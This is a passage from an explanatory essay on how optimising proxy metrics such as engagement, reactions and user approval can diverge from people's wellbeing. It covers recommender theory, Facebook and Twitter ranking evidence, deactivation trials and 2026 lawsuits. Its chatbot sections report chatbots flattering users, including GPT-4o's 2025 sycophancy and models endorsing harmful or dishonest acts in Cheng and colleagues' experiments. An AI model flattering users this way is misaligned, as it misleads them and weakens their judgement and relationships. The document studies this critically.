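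They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Optimising means keeping only the options that score highest on M, and stronger optimisation means keeping a smaller share. In most of their results, the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and the effect of optimisation depends on how often very large discrepancies occur.

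If the goal and the discrepancy both follow a normal distribution, very large discrepancies are extremely rare. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top options shrinks very slowly towards zero, but the goal keeps improving. If the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution and the goal has an upper limit, the goal improves for a while and then stays level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart's law, because further optimisation neither helps nor harms the goal. If the discrepancy follows a power law, in which huge values are rare but not negligible, the goal improves at first and then gets worse. In this *strong* version, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top options.

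In a simplified example, a team has 1,000 versions of a product, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The metric is exact for 998 of them, but a quirk adds 5 to the scores of the other two. The correlation between metric and value is about 0.8, which looks respectable. If the team keeps the 20 best-scoring versions, it gets the two quirky ones and 18 excellent ones, with an average value of about 0.94. If it keeps only the top two, it gets the quirky ones, whose value is 0.5 on average, the same as for versions picked at random.

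The example also shows that when the goal has a floor and a ceiling and the discrepancy is independent of it, over-optimisation loses all the earlier gains but does no worse on average than choosing at random. It can do worse only if the discrepancy depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options also have the scores that can overshoot the furthest. Strict selection then picks the worst options, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Compulsive use may well have this structure, since a feature that keeps someone up all night ruins her next day and also adds hours to her time spent.

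The invented product with help and pull failed for a different reason, which did not depend on extreme values. If H and P follow normal distributions, selecting existing users for high time spent will always yield a group with above-average wellbeing, however strict the cutoff. The harm came from building a product with a combination of help and pull that was rare among existing users. A team that looked for outliers in its data would not detect this problem.

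El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for cases where the discrepancy between a metric and the goal has a heavy tail. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of ρ, keeping a smaller share of the top-scoring options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is about half the options at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. Correlations between a behaviour metric and a survey answer are usually nowhere near that high, and a program that tunes a ranking formula can choose one option from far more than a hundred candidates, which is a share well below 1%.

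El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose user comes to like what she is shown. Her current taste is a weighted average of her original taste and everything she has consumed. After five recommendations, her history counts for half of her taste. The measure used to choose the algorithm assumes that her taste changes much more slowly, with five recommendations accounting for only about a tenth of it. Across the possible algorithms, the correlation between the measure and her real satisfaction was 0.8. Of 100,000 algorithms, the best one gave her a satisfaction of 56,539, while the one that scored highest on the measure gave her 986, less than 2% of that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this as evidence about real platforms, and they chose the size of the mistake in the measure themselves. The simulation does show that a test on users as they are now can miss how an algorithm will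 affect them.

### Users who differ from the average

Microsoft's researchers warned that a metric's direction can be right on average but wrong for some users. Those users can also account for most of the change in the metric. Suppose a companion app gets a warmer voice. Nine users in ten talk to it for 5 minutes more a day and gain 1 point of wellbeing, while the tenth talks to it for an extra hour and loses 6 points. Average time rises by 10.5 minutes and average wellbeing by 0.3 points, so a team that counts more time as better is right on average. Yet more than half of the extra minutes come from the users the change harms.

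*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes the medical counterpart. A treatment might lower everyone's risk of stroke, and that lower risk might lengthen everyone's life, yet the treatment could still kill some patients. Criteria based on average effects can't rule this out.

An A/B test measures averages. It can't show which users a change harmed, because nobody uses both versions over the same month. The team can compare groups, but only if it has recorded the trait that distinguishes them. Splitting the companion app's users by age might show no difference if the people who lose 6 points are those who were lonely to begin with. Splitting them by minutes of use after the change is unreliable, because the change itself affects who becomes a heavy user.

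People can also generalise too far from evidence of harm. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that CAST enrolled people who had had a heart attack, most of them recently, at a time when few such patients had surgery or other procedures to restore blood flow. Treatment guidelines then also ruled out flecainide and related drugs for people with other kinds of structural heart disease, for whom there were no relevant data. Likewise, evidence that long sessions harm some users of a companion app doesn't show that long sessions harm a student using an assistant to revise.

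If a team knows that a change helps nine users and harms one, better measurement won't settle whether to launch it. Someone has to decide how much harm to one person the others' gains can justify. Often the team has better options than launching or rejecting the change for everyone, such as leaving a warmer voice off for people who already use the app for hours a day.

### Whether retention or competition corrects the error

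A natural objection is that people will stop using a product that makes them worse off. If so, a company that looks far enough ahead doesn't need to measure wellbeing, because it will see the mistake in its return rate.

Some models support this. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), users lose interest with long use, so a platform that wants long-run engagement has a reason to suggest breaks. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) finds that optimising for engagement signals can leave users much worse off. It also finds that a sufficiently patient platform can get close to the best possible result for both users and engagement by first mixing popular and niche items to learn what each user likes. However, that policy was designed to benefit users, so the paper shows that a patient platform can serve its users with little loss of engagement, but not that pursuing retention will lead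 it to do so.

Kleinberg and colleagues see some value in counting users too. If people differ in what else they could do with their time, those with the best alternatives will be the first to leave as an app gets stickier. Longer sessions from fewer people are therefore a warning sign. But in their model a user returns as long as her net benefit is above zero, so her return doesn't show how large that benefit is. A company that replaced the richer version in the table with the padded one would cut her benefit from 9 to 1.5 without losing her. The model also assumes that she can foresee her own impulses. Someone who wrongly expects every evening to stop after ten minutes may keep coming back even when her net benefit is negative.

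The formula for help and pull makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose returning depends on H + rP, where H is help, P is pull, and r is how strongly pull brings people back relative to help. With the original budget, a team that maximises returns changes wellbeing by (1 − r)/√(1 + r²). If r is 0.5, wellbeing rises by 0.45. If r is 2, as it was for time spent, wellbeing falls by the same amount. Retention is a better metric than time spent to the extent that what prolongs a visit doesn't also bring people back.

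*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people sometimes return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compared short and long sessions at nine cut-offs between 2 and 38 minutes, and each time the users with longer sessions came back sooner. At a cut-off of 20 minutes, the median gap was about 2.7 hours. The comparison is observational, and the pattern could arise because keen users both have long sessions and return quickly. Either way, if return rate moves with time spent, it is a poor independent check on it. In favour of retention, the same analysis found that saving items and exploring a topic in depth predicted it best, while the volume of browsing was often misleading.

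Users leaving can also make other metrics look better. In a trial of lorcainide, another drug against irregular heartbeats, 9 of 48 patients on the drug had died by the sixth week, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. But among the patients doctors could still examine, severe arrhythmias were much rarer on the drug, affecting 2 of 24 people compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* uses the trial to criticise comparisons that include only the patients who remain. A satisfaction survey of an app's active users has the same defect because it leaves out everyone the app drove away.

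Competition can lower the quality of services as well as raise it, so it may not do better than retention alone. *Addictive Platforms* models services that can make themselves less worthwhile to join but harder to stop using. With more rivals, a user loses less by refusing to join any one service, so each has to offer something better. But rivals also compete for users' time, which they win by becoming more addictive. When attention is scarce, this second effect is stronger, and more competition lowers quality. Limits on use may then make consumers better off, partly because they reduce the reward for being addictive. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) also finds an ambiguous relation between competition and users' wellbeing, in markets where platforms depend on user data to make good recommendations.

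Competition helps only if people can tell which product is better for them. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, study this with software agents that choose among platforms on a user's behalf. The platforms can exaggerate how relevant their items are, and the agent learns an item's true relevance only after the user has consumed it. Suppose that a user's present platform is worth 0.5 per item and she gains access to 19 others. One of these is worth 1 per item and the rest are worth nothing, but all of them claim to be perfect. Over her first ten choices she will get at most 0.15 per item on average, compared with 0.5 if she had stayed where she was. With enough experience the agent learns which platforms to believe, and the number of choices that guarantees a gain grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

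Zheng and colleagues study exaggeration rather than compulsion, and they assume that the agent learns an item's exact value as soon as the user has consumed it. This assumption is optimistic for a product that harms people's sleep or friendships. The user may not notice the harm for months, and by then she may not know which of her apps caused it.

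## Clicks, comments and reactions in social feeds

### A score for every post

Most large social platforms rank posts much as X does, by multiplying the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and adding up the results:

score = w(like) × p(like) + w(comment) × p(comment) + w(share) × p(share) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Someone at the company chose each weight, including whether it is positive or negative. In the invented feed below, a like has a weight of 1 and a "love" reaction has a weight of 5. The last three columns show the effect of different weights on the "angry" reaction.

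| Post | p(like) | p(love) | p(angry) | Score if angry = 5 | Score if angry = 0 | Score if angry = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's baby | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.40 | **0.40** | **0.40** |
| False rumour about a politician | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 | **0.50** | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Report that a factory is polluting the local river | 0.06 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.06 | −0.19 |

With a weight of 5, the rumour comes first. With a weight of 0, the photo comes first and the river report last, although the user may well have wanted to know about the river. A sufficiently negative weight puts the report above the rumour, but also below posts that nobody would react to. The model predicts only that the rumour and the report would both make her angry, not whether she would be glad to have read them.

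In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) combine published and leaked evidence about ranking formulas with what people from seven large platforms and several universities shared at a one-day workshop. They note that a claim such as "the platform maximises clicks" is ambiguous. Clicks might be a company-wide goal, a team's target for the year, the criterion in a two-week A/B test, or just a term with a positive weight in the ranking formula. A platform can give clicks a positive weight without caring about clicks, if it believes that a feed full of clickable posts brings people back.

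In principle the platform could then work out which weights bring back the most people. But testing weights requires large, long experiments, so it can try only a few combinations. It can also look for patterns in existing data, but people who comment a lot differ from other users in ways the data don't record. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to choose the weights, so much depends on the judgement of whoever sets them.

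### Facebook's weights on anger and comments

In 2017 Facebook began to count an emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five times as valuable as a like, according to internal documents reported in the Washington Post (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*). Facebook's theory was that posts with many reactions kept people engaged. One employee warned that the weights could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and inadvertently let in more spam, abuse and clickbait (The Week, *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*). The company's data scientists later confirmed part of this warning when they found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content (Shorenstein Center, *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*).

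The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended Facebook's decision to give other reactions five times the weight of a like. It argued that people choose those reactions less often, so they are a stronger sign of interest. It also pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so giving both the same weight did far more to promote loved posts. This is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook built a formula for anger, but it doesn't settle which posts the formula promoted. The feed scores each post separately, so a post that attracts mostly angry reactions gets the full boost however many loving reactions other posts receive.

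Facebook eventually reduced the weight on "angry" to zero, as the Cato Institute also notes. An expected angry reaction now neither raises nor lowers a post's score, so a post that makes people angry can still score well if they also comment on it or share it.

In 2018, Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions". The new score still counted likes but gave more weight to comments, shares and the other reactions, according to *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*, a commentary on the Wall Street Journal's investigation of the change. The Journal's report, included in a hearing record of the U.S. Congress (2021), quotes internal memos in which Facebook's researchers concluded that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because such posts drew the comments and reactions that raised their scores.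 One team wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". The researchers partly blamed the heavy weight given to reshared posts, which were unusually likely to contain misinformation or violent content.

Facebook's experiments had found little wrong with the new formula. The company kept some users on the old formula as a *holdout*, a comparison group that doesn't get a change. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new formula raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users of the new formula and a six-month holdout.

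The memos and the experiments can both be right. If a newspaper writes angrier headlines because of the new formula, people in the holdout see them too, so an experiment that compares the holdout with other readers will miss the harm. Testing on more readers wouldn't help. Facebook would have needed, for example, to compare whole countries or study what publishers posted before and after the change.

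Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to move political posts up the feed. Two other platforms at the workshop had also changed their ranking for political and health content. These companies evidently no longer believed that a comment on a political post meant the same thing as a comment on a friend's photo, although both are logged as the same event.

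### What Twitter's users said they wanted

A platform that judges its formula by how much people use the feed won't learn whether they wanted the posts the formula chose. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users whether they wanted the tweets chosen for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any order, so this second set is needed to see what the algorithm changed.

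Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed at random. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The table gives the difference in ratings between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
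|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (+0.24) and left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents (−0.17). Readers felt happier with the algorithm's tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the increase in happiness but thought the other three feelings would decrease, reasoning that Twitter tests its rankings for their effect on retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back.

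The bottom row of the table shows that people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices across all tweets, so predicted engagement carried some information about what they wanted. For political tweets, however, it was a misleading guide. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, but that extra time doesn't reveal users' preference for different political tweets.

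Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets using that person's own answers, giving a tweet 1 point if they wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The new top ten contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the ten the algorithm had picked. But partisanship fell mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility fell because people had rejected attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

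People who get the political tweets they ask for may hear less from their opponents but still read plenty of abuse about those opponents. Whether this is a success depends on whether the goal is to satisfy each reader or to improve political debate. The researchers avoided much of the conflict between these goals with a small change. Many tweets had equal scores, and breaking ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile to an out-group made hostile tweets much rarer without increasing the share of the feed from the reader's own side.

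The re-ranking was an exploratory analysis with a pool of only about twenty tweets, half of them already chosen by the algorithm. It also used people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict for millions of new posts. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey, and the audit captured single moments rather than months of use. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) supports the finding about emotion, as it also found that the algorithm favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

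### Chronological feeds, surveys and quality scores

A platform could drop the predictions and show the newest posts first. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed for three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The share of posts people saw that came from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, and the rate of "marginally abusive" tweets was about 8% higher.

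These results count against the idea that a feed becomes healthier once the platform stops predicting engagement. But the experiments removed the ordinary feeds' engagement and quality terms at the same time, so they don't show that the engagement terms kept the bad posts out.

Many platforms have instead added other predictions to the formula. Facebook asks some users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube asks viewers what they thought of a video. Few people see such a question and fewer answer it, so the platform trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have answered. The prediction has its own weight in the score, as a predicted click does. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using surveys about individual posts in this way. When Facebook included the "worth your time" prediction in its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views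 of misinformation fell by 12%.

Surveys have a clear advantage over clicks and comments, most of which come from a small minority of users, because a platform can survey a random sample. Predictions of survey answers, however, are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means that the model explains about 4% of the variation in answers. The model's accuracy can also vary by subject, so a platform has to check it separately on political posts, where the audit of Twitter suggests that good predictions are needed most.

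The wording of a survey question also affects the results. Most posts are worth the few seconds they take, so people rarely rate them below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube has used a scale that ran from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding", which spreads out the favourable answers. A company can also choose a question for the answers it expects. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the answers helped Facebook justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote, but they weren't independent evidence that users agreed.

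Buttons for dismissing a post also provide evidence of what people dislike. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it used signals such as clicks on a post's X button to predict dislike, and included the prediction in its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory posts became 8–10% less common. People can also report or dismiss posts strategically to hurt an opponent, a problem that random surveys don't have.

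People may want an option even if few of them use it. When users of a Meta product had to opt in to hiding the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. Inferring users' preferences from their settings alone would have led to very different conclusions in the two cases.

*Quality scores* measure the post itself and are the same for every viewer. Staff may rate posts by hand, or software may look for signs of clickbait. Posts with low quality scores often attract a lot of engagement, so demoting them tends to reduce use at first, though the effect can later reverse.

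| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovers within three months and ends above the holdout |
| Facebook removes quality terms for a random group of users | Views of posts up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |

An A/B test of a new ranking typically lasts one or two weeks. A team that relied on the early figures would have rejected the YouTube change, which eventually raised use, and kept the Facebook change, which eventually lowered it. YouTube had a similar experience in 2012, when it began optimizing for clicks and watch time together instead of clicks alone. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose.

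The examples come from a company's own account and from leaked documents, and failures may have gone unpublished. They also measure success by later use, so they show that clickbait can be bad for business in the long run, but not how much removing it helps anyone. The evidence for surveys is even thinner. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictions was associated with better long-term retention, though others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence.

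### Whether people are better off without the feed

Even large changes to ranking usually move general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Under the usual statistical conventions, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05, and about 39,000 to detect one of 0.02. A survey of a few thousand users that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that a change had no effect. An average change of 1% may also reflect a 10% change for a tenth of users and none for the rest.

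In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested the effects of giving up Facebook entirely. They randomly assigned some of 2,897 users to deactivate it for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time with family and friends and watching television alone. Their subjective wellbeing improved. They knew less about the news but were less politically polarised.

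After four weeks away from Facebook, participants in the experiment used it less than before and put a lower value on having it. If a break can change what the app is worth to someone, her earlier use was a doubtful guide to its value. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) gives another reason for doubt, that many people use social media because other people do. Someone may be right to stay on an app that all her friends use and still prefer that none of them used it. Her behaviour wouldn't reveal this preference, because she can't make everyone else leave with her.

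A much larger trial before the 2020 presidential election found smaller effects than such arguments might suggest. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who used the app for at least 15 minutes a day. About a quarter were offered $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest were offered $25 to stay off it for one week. The researchers asked participants how much of the time they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers into an index.

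Giving up Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041. These gains would move the median user from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th and 51.6th, respectively. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so giving up Facebook had about 22% of that effect and giving up Instagram about 15%. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they tested.

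Some groups gained more than these averages. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations from leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group by age and sex. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation, but it is consistent with the common worry about young women on Instagram. People over 35 gained more from leaving Facebook than younger people did.

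Phone data from participants who agreed to tracking help explain why the effects were small. People who left Instagram spent the freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. The experiment therefore came closer to comparing Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing than with time offline. It also can't show how much of the effect came from ranking by engagement, because people lost their friends' photos and their groups along with the algorithm. Fewer than 1% of those invited completed the study, and it took place during an unusually tense election.

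Other evidence is mixed. A review that pooled experiments on breaks from social media found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. The World Happiness Report (2026) finds that, among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school is four times the gap between heavy and light users of social media. Such comparisons can't separate cause from effect. Allcott and colleagues found that, in their own data, the standard non-experimental methods gave answers that differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

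### Court rulings in 2026

Courts have begun to decide whether a company is responsible when the design of its product harms a particular user. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said she had become addicted to both as a child. According to Financial Express' *Meta, Google hit with $6M verdict over dangerous designs for kids*, Meta has to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. Her lawyers focused on design rather than content, which made it harder for the companies to avoid liability. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) lists infinite scrolling and algorithmic recommendations among the features the lawyers blamed for her anxiety and depression.

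Meta's lawyers pointed to Kaley's difficult home life as the cause. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict, and Google said it would appeal. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Her case is the first of nearly 2,500 in a consolidated proceeding. Another trial of Meta began in August, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, puts the possible damages at up to $1 trillion.

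The jury's finding is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation trials. The jury decided what happened to one heavy user who started in childhood, while the trials enrolled only adults, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

One ruling directly limits an engagement metric. In August 2026 a judge fined Meta $567 million for creating a public nuisance and ordered it to block people under 18 from using Facebook and Instagram for more than 90 hours a month, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026). The limit is about three hours a day. Adults who kept the apps in the 2020 trial averaged 51 minutes a day on Facebook and 25 on Instagram, so it would affect only very heavy users. Meta can still treat any increase in use below the limit as a success.

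## Training chatbots on users' approval

A social feed can only show posts that people have already written, but training a chatbot on users' approval changes what it writes. Whatever users approve of becomes more common in every conversation. Users approve of correct and useful answers, but also of being told they are right.

### From a thumbs-up to a trained model

A developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Next, the developer trains it on users' approval. Users usually express this by giving an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing which of two answers to the same question they prefer. The choice between two answers is easier to interpret, because a thumbs-up may only mean that the question was easy or the user was generous.

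Users rate only a small share of the answers they see, and training requires a score for millions of new ones. The developer therefore trains a second model, a *preference model*, to predict the ratings, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their raters' picks. For side-by-side choices, the usual method gives each answer a score r and assumes that

probability that a user prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

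An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula has no term for people's reasons, so if they like accuracy and agreement, both will raise an answer's score.

The developer then combines this score with other reward signals. OpenAI also considers whether answers agree with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Many developers also generate training examples from such documents, although *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that human feedback still plays a central role. Finally, reinforcement learning makes answers with a high combined score more likely.

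Small changes to the score can add up to a large change in the answers. Suppose a user has stopped speaking to her sister over a forgotten birthday and asks whether she was right. The model could flatter her by saying yes, or it could candidly sympathise and ask whether her sister knows why the user is upset. The existing signals score the candid answer 0.30 points higher. The team then develops three improvements, each useful for some other purpose, but each also shifts the difference by 0.12 points in favour of the flattering answer. If the team uses Ziegler's penalty with β = 0.1, and the original model was equally likely to write either answer, the fully trained model will choose between them as follows.

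| Improvements included | Lead of the flattering answer | How often the model flatters |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 5% |
| Any one | −0.18 | 14% |
| Any two | −0.06 | 35% |
| All three | +0.06 | 65% |

If the team tests each improvement separately, it will see flattery rise by about 9 percentage points each time, and it may accept this for the other benefits. If it added up the three increases, it would expect 33% flattery from the combined model, about half the true figure.

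### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI believes that a combination of changes made ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model, combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward it. OpenAI did not say how the signals were weighted or what the primary one measured.

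Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision to launch in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the update, picked the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with some users. Four unnamed employees said that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI has said, more vaguely, that the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

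OpenAI also had people try the model by hand. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH felt off to the team because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Three employees recalled that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. But if the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a more specific warning than it has acknowledged.

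OpenAI says it launched the update because of good results with users, and that doing so was the wrong call. Its launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged more serious effects, including answers that fuelled anger or urged people to act on impulse. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

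The version OpenAI restored, which it described as more balanced, was the March update, known as GG, and it had a similar fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that more than one recent update was "too sycophant-y", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test compares only the versions in it, so a chatbot can become more flattering with every update while each new version does better than the last in its test.

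The tests of HH had another weakness. OpenAI had added thumbs ratings to the reward signal, and it also uses them as a metric in its A/B tests. The test could show that training had raised approval, but not whether higher approval was good. The public complaints don't settle that question either, because they came from OpenAI's most vocal users. The users in the A/B test had liked HH on average, and OpenAI later changed its mind about what their approval meant.

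The two accounts also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its post, OpenAI describes the ratings as one of several changes that may have contributed, and adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI could fix the fault by reducing one weight if the ratings alone were responsible, but it has to test the finished model if the changes caused the fault in combination.

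OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as problems with deception, reliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and publish known limitations with each update.

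These changes make sycophancy a guardrail, but they don't remove approval from the target. OpenAI still says the thumbs signal is often useful, and it did not promise to stop training on it. Training can therefore still encourage kinds of flattery that the new tests don't detect. The promise to act on testers' impressions also depends on someone being willing to reject a version that users like, which OpenAI failed to do in April.

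### Flattering advice about real conflicts

The GPT-4o episode shows that users can approve of a model that behaves badly, but nobody measured how its flattery affected their decisions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first checked how common flattery was by giving 11 models requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

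They also used 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. When the models clearly approved or disapproved, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. A typical model gave only 1,432 such clear answers, so the share of all the acts that it endorsed was much smaller. The tests ran between March and August 2025 and included GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the figures describe an earlier generation of models than those of late 2026.

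Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots. Both chatbots were GPT-4o, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

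Afterwards, participants rated themselves and the advice on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were for the flattering version than for the disapproving one.

| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
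| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the flattering chatbot were about 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to return. A developer comparing the two chatbots on ratings or intended return visits would have chosen the flattering one.

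A possible reason for the effect is that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote a message to that person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

The experiments measured intentions immediately after one exchange, so they don't show who later apologised. They also don't show how much of the difference came from flattery, because the other chatbot was told to disapprove and some of the gap may reflect people becoming more contrite after criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

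Repair may also not always have been the better outcome. The Reddit community had judged the person in the imagined dilemmas to be in the wrong, but the live chats were about participants' own conflicts. The researchers had sought conflicts in ambiguous areas, such as excluding someone or setting boundaries in a relationship, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right.

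### How people rated risky conversations with Claude

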